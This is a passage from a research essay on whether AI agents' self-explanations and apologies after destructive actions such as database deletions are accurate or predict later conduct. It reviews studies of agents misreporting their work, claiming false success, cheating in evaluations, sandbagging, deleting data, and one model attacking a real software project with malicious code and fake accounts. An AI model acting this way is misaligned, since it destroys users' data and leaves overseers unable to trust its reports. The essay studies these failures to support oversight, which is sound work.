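The ability was narrow. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they failed on longer outputs, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. These failures matter more here than the successes with single characters, because an agent's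 work consists of long outputs and its explanations often follow a challenge from the user.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model predicts itself better than another model can simply because the two differ in training data or design. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, although good performance on one task does not readily carry over to another. Even so, a model's prediction of its response is easier to verify than its explanation of that response. Binder and colleagues could check a prediction by running the model, but running it would not show why it responded as it did.

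### Experiments on activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by creating the internal cause himself. He recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result was a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept. He then multiplied v by a strength, α, and added it to the activations, h, at one layer of the model, giving h + αv. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

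Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word for the concept, so the model could not have inferred the concept from its own output.

In another test, closer to the situation of an agent facing an angry user, Lindsey made the model's reply a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically apologised and called the word an accident. It accepted the word as intended more often when he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared. Injecting it into later activations had no similar effect.

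The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the output, which is the kind of access that Sarkar doubts. But when the model accepted the word, it also made up a story about why bread had come to mind, which left out the true cause, Lindsey's injection. So a model can have some information about its earlier state and still give a false reason for what it did.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much the first result proves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layers, one model, Qwen3-235B, detected an injection in 53.9% of trials but named the concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual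 and then guess what it is.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect an internal change at all. They added trials in which they injected nothing and the prompt instead told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Models often reported these as injections. Even when the prompt offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance at telling it apart from injection. A general sensitivity to odd situations would explain both results.

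*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that models can introspect. It traces Gemma 3 27B's detection of the disturbance to a specific circuit, in which some components respond to it and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Removing the part of the model's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false reports from zero to 7.3%. Current models may therefore be able to report more about their internal states than they normally do.

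In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. In the best setting, OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But a simple statistical classifier reading the model's activations reached 99.1%, and the classifier beat chance even on an untrained version of the network. The location of the disturbance was easy to recover, so a model that reports it need not have wider access to its own computation.

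These experiments rule out the strongest version of Sarkar's claim, that a model's statements about itself can never reflect its internal state, but they give little support to an agent's account of a deletion. An injected concept is a single strong, artificial disturbance that the researchers already know about. A deletion late in a job may depend on dozens of results, instructions and habits from training, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could identify which of them had mattered.

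### Human confabulation and a test that only machines allow

People also give sincere but false reasons for what they do, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, summarised by Wu, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they cited differences that did not exist. People who confabulate are not lying, because they believe what they say, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out about patients with brain damage.

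Wu found a similar effect in the kind of work used to train chatbots. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI replies, and on some trials the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice 91% of these swaps, and some defended the substituted reply in detail.

An investigator can come close to rerunning an agent's decision under changed conditions, which is impossible with a shopper's choice of stockings. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that removes one sentence at a time from an agent's context and measures how much the probability of its action changes. Applied to a deletion, this could show whether the rule against guessing influenced the command, and whether an error message or an earlier result influenced it more. The test requires the same model and the full context from just before the deletion, so only someone who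 has kept both can run it.

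## How accurate models' accounts of themselves are

After a deletion, an agent usually explains both what it did and why. Logs can confirm its actions but not its reasons, such as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour, rather than just sounding plausible, its "faithfulness". They can seldom observe the cause directly, so they often test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

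### Predicting a model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence that models' explanations are accurate. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and cites his chest pain. A reader would expect the same answer for a patient with the same pain who differs only in cholesterol. If the model changes its answer, its explanation left out something that affected the decision.

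The researchers built 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and life-or-death choices on the road. Each of 18 models answered the first case in a pair and explained its answer. A separate model, the predictor, then guessed how the first model would answer the second case, once given only the first answer and once given both the answer and the explanation. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

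They call their measure normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the room for improvement. For example, if predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, they would have gained 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, for an NSG of about 27%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made predictions perfect, and a negative score that they made predictions less accurate.

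All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In plain accuracy, the gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be perfectly predicted. But Qwen3-32B scored only 35.6%, while a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%.

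Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation helps a predictor more than another sensible explanation would. They replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family of models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, also showed the advantage. This fits the introspection experiments described earlier.

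The advantage is small, though. Explanations by the GPT-5 models scored 35.9%, and other models' explanations of the same answers scored 31.7%. Other models could therefore provide most of the predictive value from the question and answer alone. If the same is true of deletions, a second model reading the log could provide most of the value of the agent's own explanation.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

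Explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes cases. Explaining why it broke a rule is arguably more like explaining an answer to a moral dilemma for an agent, because in both cases some reasons sound more respectable than others.

Each test case also had a short list of features and a yes-or-no answer, and the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. An agent's deletion, by contrast, may come after hours of commands and results, and the person asking about it may be furious. Mayne and colleagues also warn that an average gain may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A user who has lost a database has only one explanation and can't tell from reading it whether it is misleading. The result still justifies treating the explanation as a lead to follow up.

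### Whether explanations help people

The predictors in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a similar test with 28 volunteers as well as model judges. The volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a variation of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

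The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the wider test with model judges, the weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15.

Volunteers predicted the model's answers best when its explanation included a criterion they could apply to the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible pupils helped with a follow-up about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. But some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

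The study was small and used an old model. Some of the added confidence may also have come from considering the same question twice. The gap between confidence and accuracy still matters, because an agent's detailed account of a deletion could convince readers that they know the cause, and they might stop investigating.

### Fluent self-criticism and poor judgement

The PocketOS agent listed its own failings thoroughly, but a study from October 2026 gives a reason to doubt that such a list shows good insight into its weaknesses. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and the 45-year-old's was a casual one about hockey tickets, so anyone who associated formal writing with age would guess wrong.

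Each model matched the answers to the writers and stated its confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model why it had made its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models had no information about where the texts came from.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
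|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 did worse than random guessing, which would get a third of the matches right. It was the most confident of the six models, but its explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user and 68 mentioned stereotyping. GPT-4o was wrong about as often and mentioned stereotyping only twice. How much a model criticized itself seems to have depended more on its style than on how badly it had done.

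Models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of the 603 sessions. This is weak evidence that they readily accept fault, because in many of the sessions the model had made no mistake.

The experiment shows that a fluent diagnosis is poor evidence of good judgement. It doesn't quite establish Lee's conclusion that such explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been correct, since Lee also thinks the models mistook a formal style for a sign of age. A model can correctly identify its error and still repeat it in the next session, which starts without any memory of the last.

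The study has only three texts, and Lee counted mentions of stereotyping with an automated word search that can't distinguish self-blame from other uses of the word. But the study resembles what happens after a deletion, in that the model makes a mistake, a person reveals it, and the model explains. A user deciding whether to let the same agent access a database again should give little weight to how perceptive its explanation sounds.

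### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to report their own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. Ordinary training combines many qualities of an answer, such as correctness, helpfulness and style, into a single reward, so a model may get a higher reward by hiding a fault than by admitting it. OpenAI's method rewards honesty separately.

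1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward applies to the answer.
2. A further message instructs the model to write a confession, which is a separate report on its own compliance.
3. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
4. A second reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

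A model that cheats in its answer and admits it can therefore collect both rewards. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the lengths look right, although some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

A model might also learn to cheat on the confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. When the model has to confess, a lie may again have a 50% chance of success. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the grader can easily check it. If an honest confession convinces the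 grader more than half the time, it earns more reward on average than a lie.

OpenAI tested this idea by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, as in the letter. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures to comply.

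OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which it describes as the probability that the model breaks its instructions and then does not confess. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

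Li et al. (2026) obtained encouraging results with a different training method. In *Spilling the Beans*, they fine-tuned models to report on themselves and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Without this fine-tuning, the model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

The failures of OpenAI's method matter most for destructive actions. Barak and colleagues found that models confess less reliably when they break an instruction out of confusion than when they do so intentionally. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. A model cannot report a mistake it has not noticed, even if it can report deliberate cheating.

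Many destructive errors look like confusion. The script in the September 2026 case was meant to remove only an old copy, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed what its command would affect. If someone had asked either agent for a confession right after the command, before any sign of the loss reached its context, it might well have reported a successful clean-up. Once the user writes that the database is gone, the agent can easily admit the deletion, but the user already knows about it.

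A model can also confess what it did but leave out why. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training and found improvement on most tests. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The test's instructions included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most cases where the confession fell short, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An agent could likewise fully admit to a deletion without explaining what led to it.

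The 4.4% figure for OpenAI's confessions can't be applied to an ordinary agent's apology, which is part of the main conversation, where training also rewards tone and helpfulness. Confession training could make future agents' reports more useful to investigators, especially when an agent has knowingly ignored a rule, but OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it."

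### What agents report about their own work

Tests of working agents are less encouraging, even on plain matters of fact. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents based on twelve models by asking them to review collections of files and report how they had done it. The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

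Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59% to 96% depending on the model. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

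Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the percentages don't apply to all agent work. The agents also wrote these reports before anyone had found a problem, whereas an apology for a deletion usually comes afterwards. But the facts the agents misreported were in their own context, and any of the agents could have written that the review was incomplete.

The wording of the request may explain part of this. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an agent had sent a query but never received the result. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing result and fill in a form with a section for anything unresolved. It stated that nothing was unresolved in 71 of the 100 forms, and in 70 when the test was run again.

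When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the same model answered yes for all 110 logs in that check. All of them did have missing data, so the check can't show how often the model would report missing data when there was none. It does suggest that the model could find the problem when asked about it directly. This is another reason to ask an agent about specific commands rather than for a summary of the session.

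Some agents do report failure without such prompting. *Truthgate* (2026) tested a small model on coding tasks that were impossible to complete and reports that the model never hid a failure in 36 runs. The tasks were simple, and each had one visible contradiction, so the agent was unlikely to misunderstand what had gone wrong.

Models' accounts of their own misconduct vary more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where agents must follow set rules while breaking into simulated systems. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently acknowledge this when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

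*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was far less self-critical than the one at PocketOS. Another agent told it not to install a tool. It acknowledged the message but later went ahead with the installation. It then described the incident as a technical failure caused by a missing software component, not as a breach of policy.

An agent may leave relevant information out of its report even when that information appears in its reasoning, so misunderstanding can't explain every incomplete account. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents recognised the conflict between a faulty test and the task's specification in their written reasoning in 454 of 467 cheating episodes, but what they then told the user varied widely from model to model.

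### Evidence from real use

Developers also encounter inaccurate reports in everyday work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its work, typically by claiming success too early. The overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

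These figures include only problems that developers noticed and mentioned in the conversation. They are also weak evidence about serious losses, because Tang and colleagues classified only 11 episodes as hard-to-reverse damage.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files and examined the agent's reaction wherever a report described it. In 68% of those cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results or steps for recovering the data. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

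People choose which incidents to post about, so these percentages may not hold for incidents in general. A dramatic apology probably makes a user more likely to post, yet apologies were still much less common than silence. Users therefore may not be able to rely on an agent to admit what it did.

Zhong and colleagues did not check whether the apologetic agents gave the right reasons. No known study has checked this for deletions, and *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) describes systematic honesty testing as underdeveloped more generally. The experiments with yes-or-no questions tested the reasons models gave but involved no destructive actions, while the studies of working agents mostly tested whether the agents reported events truthfully.

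Researchers could test an agent's explanation directly by extending the method described earlier, in which they change the agent's saved context and measure the effect on its action. If an agent wrote that it had mistaken a live volume for a test volume, they could add a clear label to the volume and count how often the agent still deleted it. They would also need to change factors the agent had not mentioned, such as the error message just before the command. If the label made little difference but removing the error message stopped most of the deletions, a user who relied on the agent's explanation would have fixed the wrong thing.

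## Whether an apology predicts what the agent does next

An apology that gives the wrong reasons could still help predict how the agent will behave. A user who has just recovered a database has to decide whether to let the same agent continue. If agents that apologise later worked more carefully than agents that don't, the apology would help the user decide. Researchers can test this by setting up the same situation hundreds of times and counting how often each outcome follows.

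### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A builder's promise to turn up on Monday is cheap talk. A deposit that the customer keeps if the builder doesn't come is a costly signal. It is convincing because a builder who didn't intend to come would be less willing to pay it. If unreliable builders could afford the deposit as easily as reliable ones, customers would learn nothing from it.

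Cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages, can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If two friends lose each other in a station, each has reason to believe the other's "I'll wait by the clock" because both want to meet. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes pairs of agents that exchanged such messages before each round of a game, in games ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one in which cooperating is always the best choice. As the title indicates, the messages made play more stable.

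An agent's apology would predict better conduct if agents that are going to do better apologise more often than agents that aren't. This can be true even though the agent loses nothing if it makes the same error again. A doctor learns something from a cough in the same way, because people with a chest infection cough more than people without one.

### A routine apology under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a user should learn from an apology. The figures here are invented, because nobody appears to have measured how often agents repeat a destructive error. Suppose 1,000 agents have each made one, and 200 of them (20%) will repeat it if they get the chance. If 95% of those 200 apologise, as do 98% of the other 800, then 190 apologies come from agents that will repeat the error and 784 from agents that won't. An agent that has apologised therefore has about a 19.5% chance of repeating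 the error if it gets the chance, compared with 20% for all 1,000 agents.

P(repeat | apology) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.80) = 0.190 / 0.974 ≈ 19.5%

The apology should lower the user's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 19.5%, because agents that will repeat the error apologise almost as often as agents that won't. If 30% of the first group apologised, compared with 90% of the second, an apology would lower the risk to 7.7%. A more eloquent apology doesn't change the estimate unless the agents that won't repeat the error also tend to be more eloquent.

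A missing apology would be more informative. In the first example, 10 of the 26 agents that don't apologise will repeat the error, a risk of about 38%. But users would rarely get this warning, because 974 of the 1,000 agents apologise.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked agents how committed they were to following their rules, then put them under pressure to break them. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and every answer scored at least 4. The agents broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Those rates are low, but an operator could not have used the commitment scores to pick out the runs in which agents would break the rules.

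### Apologies and next moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do after they apologise. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and try to get as few penalty points as they can. In the standard version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Two other versions changed the penalties but kept this basic conflict.

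Ufeoshi and colleagues told each model how a round had ended, for instance that it had defected while its opponent cooperated, without having it play that round. The model then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. In a second prompt, the researchers revealed both players' decisions and asked for the next move. The opponent was always another copy of the same model. Imposing the outcome let Ufeoshi and colleagues put every model in each situation equally often, including situations it would seldom have reached by itself.

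The data consist of 8,640 records from four models. In 7,680 of these, the prompt also described one earlier round, including who had apologised after it. The table combines the trials with and without this history and leaves out a later experiment on compensation.

| Model | Who defected in the imposed round | Cooperated next, after apologising | Cooperated next, without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
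| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only this model | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both players | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the opponent | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both players | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | Only this model | 96% | Too few cases |
| GPT-5.5 | Both players | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Only this model | 99% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both players | 99% | Too few cases |

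Claude's apologies for its own defection were a fairly good sign that it would cooperate next, although it defected again after about a quarter of them. The history in the prompt may explain part of this pattern, because a history of mutual apology could have encouraged both the new apology and the cooperation. Claude apologised for its own defection in about 70% of trials when the history stated that both players had apologised before, and in 23% when it stated that only Claude had. But Claude also cooperated more often after apologising in the trials without a history, so the history is probably not the whole explanation.

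After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated about half as often when it apologised as when it didn't. Anyone reassured by the apology would have trusted it more when it was more likely to defect. Mistral also apologised when it had done nothing wrong. In all 30 trials where it had cooperated, its opponent had defected, and the prompt gave no history, both apologised and then both defected.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they hadn't, so their apologies were accurate about the past. But the apologies could not be used to predict whether a model would cooperate or defect next, because there were hardly any defections without an apology to compare them with. Both models usually went on to cooperate. An observer could learn that from their record of moves, and the apology would add almost nothing, as in the invented example.

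### Stated reasons and promises in the game

The reasons the models chose from the list were no better a guide to what they did next. When Claude had been the only one to defect and chose "repair trust" as its reason, both players cooperated in the next round in about 74% of trials with a history. When Mistral had been the only one to defect and chose the same reason, both cooperated in about 23% and both defected in about 49%.

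The models did not always act on the explicit promises or proposals in their messages. In one trial, Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round", and then both players defected. In another, Claude proposed that both players choose Option B, the cooperative move, and then chose Option A. Ufeoshi and colleagues selected these exchanges as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happened.

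In other trials, a model seems to have confused the two options. Claude once suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA", although Option A meant defecting. The model may have matched its words to the wrong move, so it would be wrong to call this a broken promise. An agent that mistakes a live volume for a test volume could likewise delete live data after promising not to.

The comparisons in the table are associations, since the models chose when to apologise. Researchers would have to make a model apologise in randomly chosen trials, and prevent it in the others, to find out whether apologising changes the next move. The game also differs from most deletions because defecting is a deliberate choice with a possible benefit, while an agent that deletes a database often seems to have misunderstood something. The models played only against copies of themselves and made only one further move,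 immediately after the apology. The percentages therefore can't be applied to deletions, but the differences between models are a reason not to assume that an apology means the same thing from every agent.

### Apologies with compensation

If apologies predict little because the model gives up nothing to make them, accepting a penalty might make them more informative. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 480 records and no history. A model that apologised could take on some of its opponent's penalty points. No model took on points when it had cooperated in the imposed round. The table covers the trials in which only the model had defected, and the last three columns include only trials in which it took on points.

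| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Model cooperated next | Opponent cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

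The payment was not a reliable sign of cooperation. Both players cooperated in only 3 of the 14 trials in which Claude paid, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without paying. Mistral paid every time and still defected in 40% of the trials that followed. It also paid in all 30 trials after mutual defection, and in 21 of them both players defected again.

Gemini's payments did not help predict its own next move either, because it also cooperated in all 22 trials in which it apologised without paying. The payments may have influenced its opponent, which cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but only 4 of the 22 without one. This is an association in a small sample, but it fits the idea that a costly apology is more persuasive to its recipient.

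A costly signal separates reliable senders from unreliable ones only if sending it is harder for the unreliable ones. These payments probably did not meet that condition. The points existed only in the prompt, and the experiment ended after the next move, so a model that paid gave up nothing it could have used later. An agent that offered a user "compensation" would be in much the same position unless someone had given it something of its own to lose.

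### Statements and conduct in other tests

Other experiments confirm that the reliability of a model's statements can vary with the situation. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. When a model departed from its announcement, the departure was usually already in its private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and depart from almost every announcement in another. An agent that kept its word while tidying files may therefore not keep it when its task changes.

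*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also reports that models broke public promises when they could gain from it. This finding is weaker evidence about promises an agent writes itself, because the experimenters wrote the ones in the study.

A more realistic example comes from an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, during which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the moment just before the submission in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, October 2026). They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the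 maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it still attacked in every run with all 16. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they had called the attack harmful when asked. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

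An apology is also an answer to a question about the agent's conduct, so the same gap between what an agent says and what it does could affect it. After a deletion, an agent may correctly write that it should have checked the volume first, yet still skip the check during another long job. The investigators did not test this directly, since they asked their questions before an attack, not after one.

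### What can carry a lesson forward

The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, are the same after the apology as they were before the deletion. For the agent to act differently next time, the weights, the text it receives or the actions available to it have to change.

An apology stays in the context for the rest of the session and can influence later commands, as any other text there can. The game experiment tested this influence under favorable conditions, because the second prompt restated the apologies just before the model chose its move. But the influence ends with the session, or sooner if the apology is replaced by a summary that omits the lesson.

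A saved memory can carry the lesson into later sessions if the agent has a memory tool and uses it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models promise things they cannot do, such as remembering a preference "next time" without any memory. They gave 293 requests to four small open-weight models that had no tools and no information about their own limits. In 45.9% of responses, the models made a promise they could not keep or claimed to have done something they hadn't. The automated checker tended to flag too many responses, but the rate was still at least 31.5% after the researchers discounted its probable false alarms.

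Requests to remember something produced these failures 82% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a much lower overall rate, 4.4%, although it also judged the responses. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

When Tang, Shen and colleagues gave the small models a memory tool, 10.4% of responses still contained a false claim, typically that the model had saved something when it had not called the tool. A user who reads "I've noted this for the future" can check the log for the call that saved the note. If there is no such call, the agent will start its next session without the note.

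A person can also add a rule to the agent's standing instructions, so that every later session begins with it. Such a rule can have a large effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to Mythos 5's summary stating that it must not attack, the attacks fell from every run to 3 of 25 runs. That rate would still be far too high for an agent with access to a live database.

Changing what an agent can do depends less on its cooperation than giving it instructions does. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told older models to open files one at a time without using scripts or other agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials but ignored the instruction every time. When Shin removed the tools that let models delegate the work, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. In these tests, the available tools predicted behaviour much better than the model's agreement did. Shin's claim that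 this gap between agreement and behaviour is inevitable under common training methods goes well beyond the evidence.

Retraining changes the weights, so it can affect every later session and every user. But the developer decides whether to retrain, and a user who has lost data can't know whether the next version's training will include anything about the incident. Training could also improve a model's descriptions of its conduct more than the conduct itself. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the training details needed to test this.

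### Grovelling and written reflection

An apology can influence the rest of the session, so it might also make the agent's work worse. Sean Goedecke argued this in *Do not yell at the language model*, a few days after the Replit case became news. A language model continues a conversation in a way that fits what is already there, so it tends to act as a competent assistant if the earlier messages came from one. A visible mistake makes the assistant look less competent, and further mistakes then fit the conversation better. Goedecke therefore advises against making the model dwell on its failure. He suggests that users correct it briefly and move on, or start a new conversation. He thinks the best option, where the product allows it, is to rewrite the user's message from before the mistake.

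Goedecke offers no data, and his argument is not specific to apologies. If a visible mistake lowers the quality of later work, the failed command and its results should do so even when the user responds calmly. A long apology would add text of the same kind, but nobody knows how much difference that makes. He also notes that later training sets many of an assistant's traits, which would limit how far a few bad messages could shift them.

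There is evidence that writing about a failure can help an agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint before each of an agent's actions. When a reviewer, the same model with a different prompt, judges that an attempt is failing, the system returns both the environment and the agent's context to an earlier checkpoint, but keeps a written reflection from the failed attempt for the agent to use in the next one.

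The reflection records the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the latest one failed. It leaves out the agent's current state, because the rollback would make that information false. For example, if the system returned the agent to a point before it had found a key, a note that it was holding the key would mislead it.

Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to test the parts of the system separately on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. An ordinary agent with neither reflection nor rollback completed 67.89% of tasks, compared with 69.37% with rollback alone, 70.48% with reflection alone and 76.75% with both. Most of the benefit came from combining the two. Reflection alone could not undo the effects of a bad action, and the agent could still repeat the action if it had only rollback.

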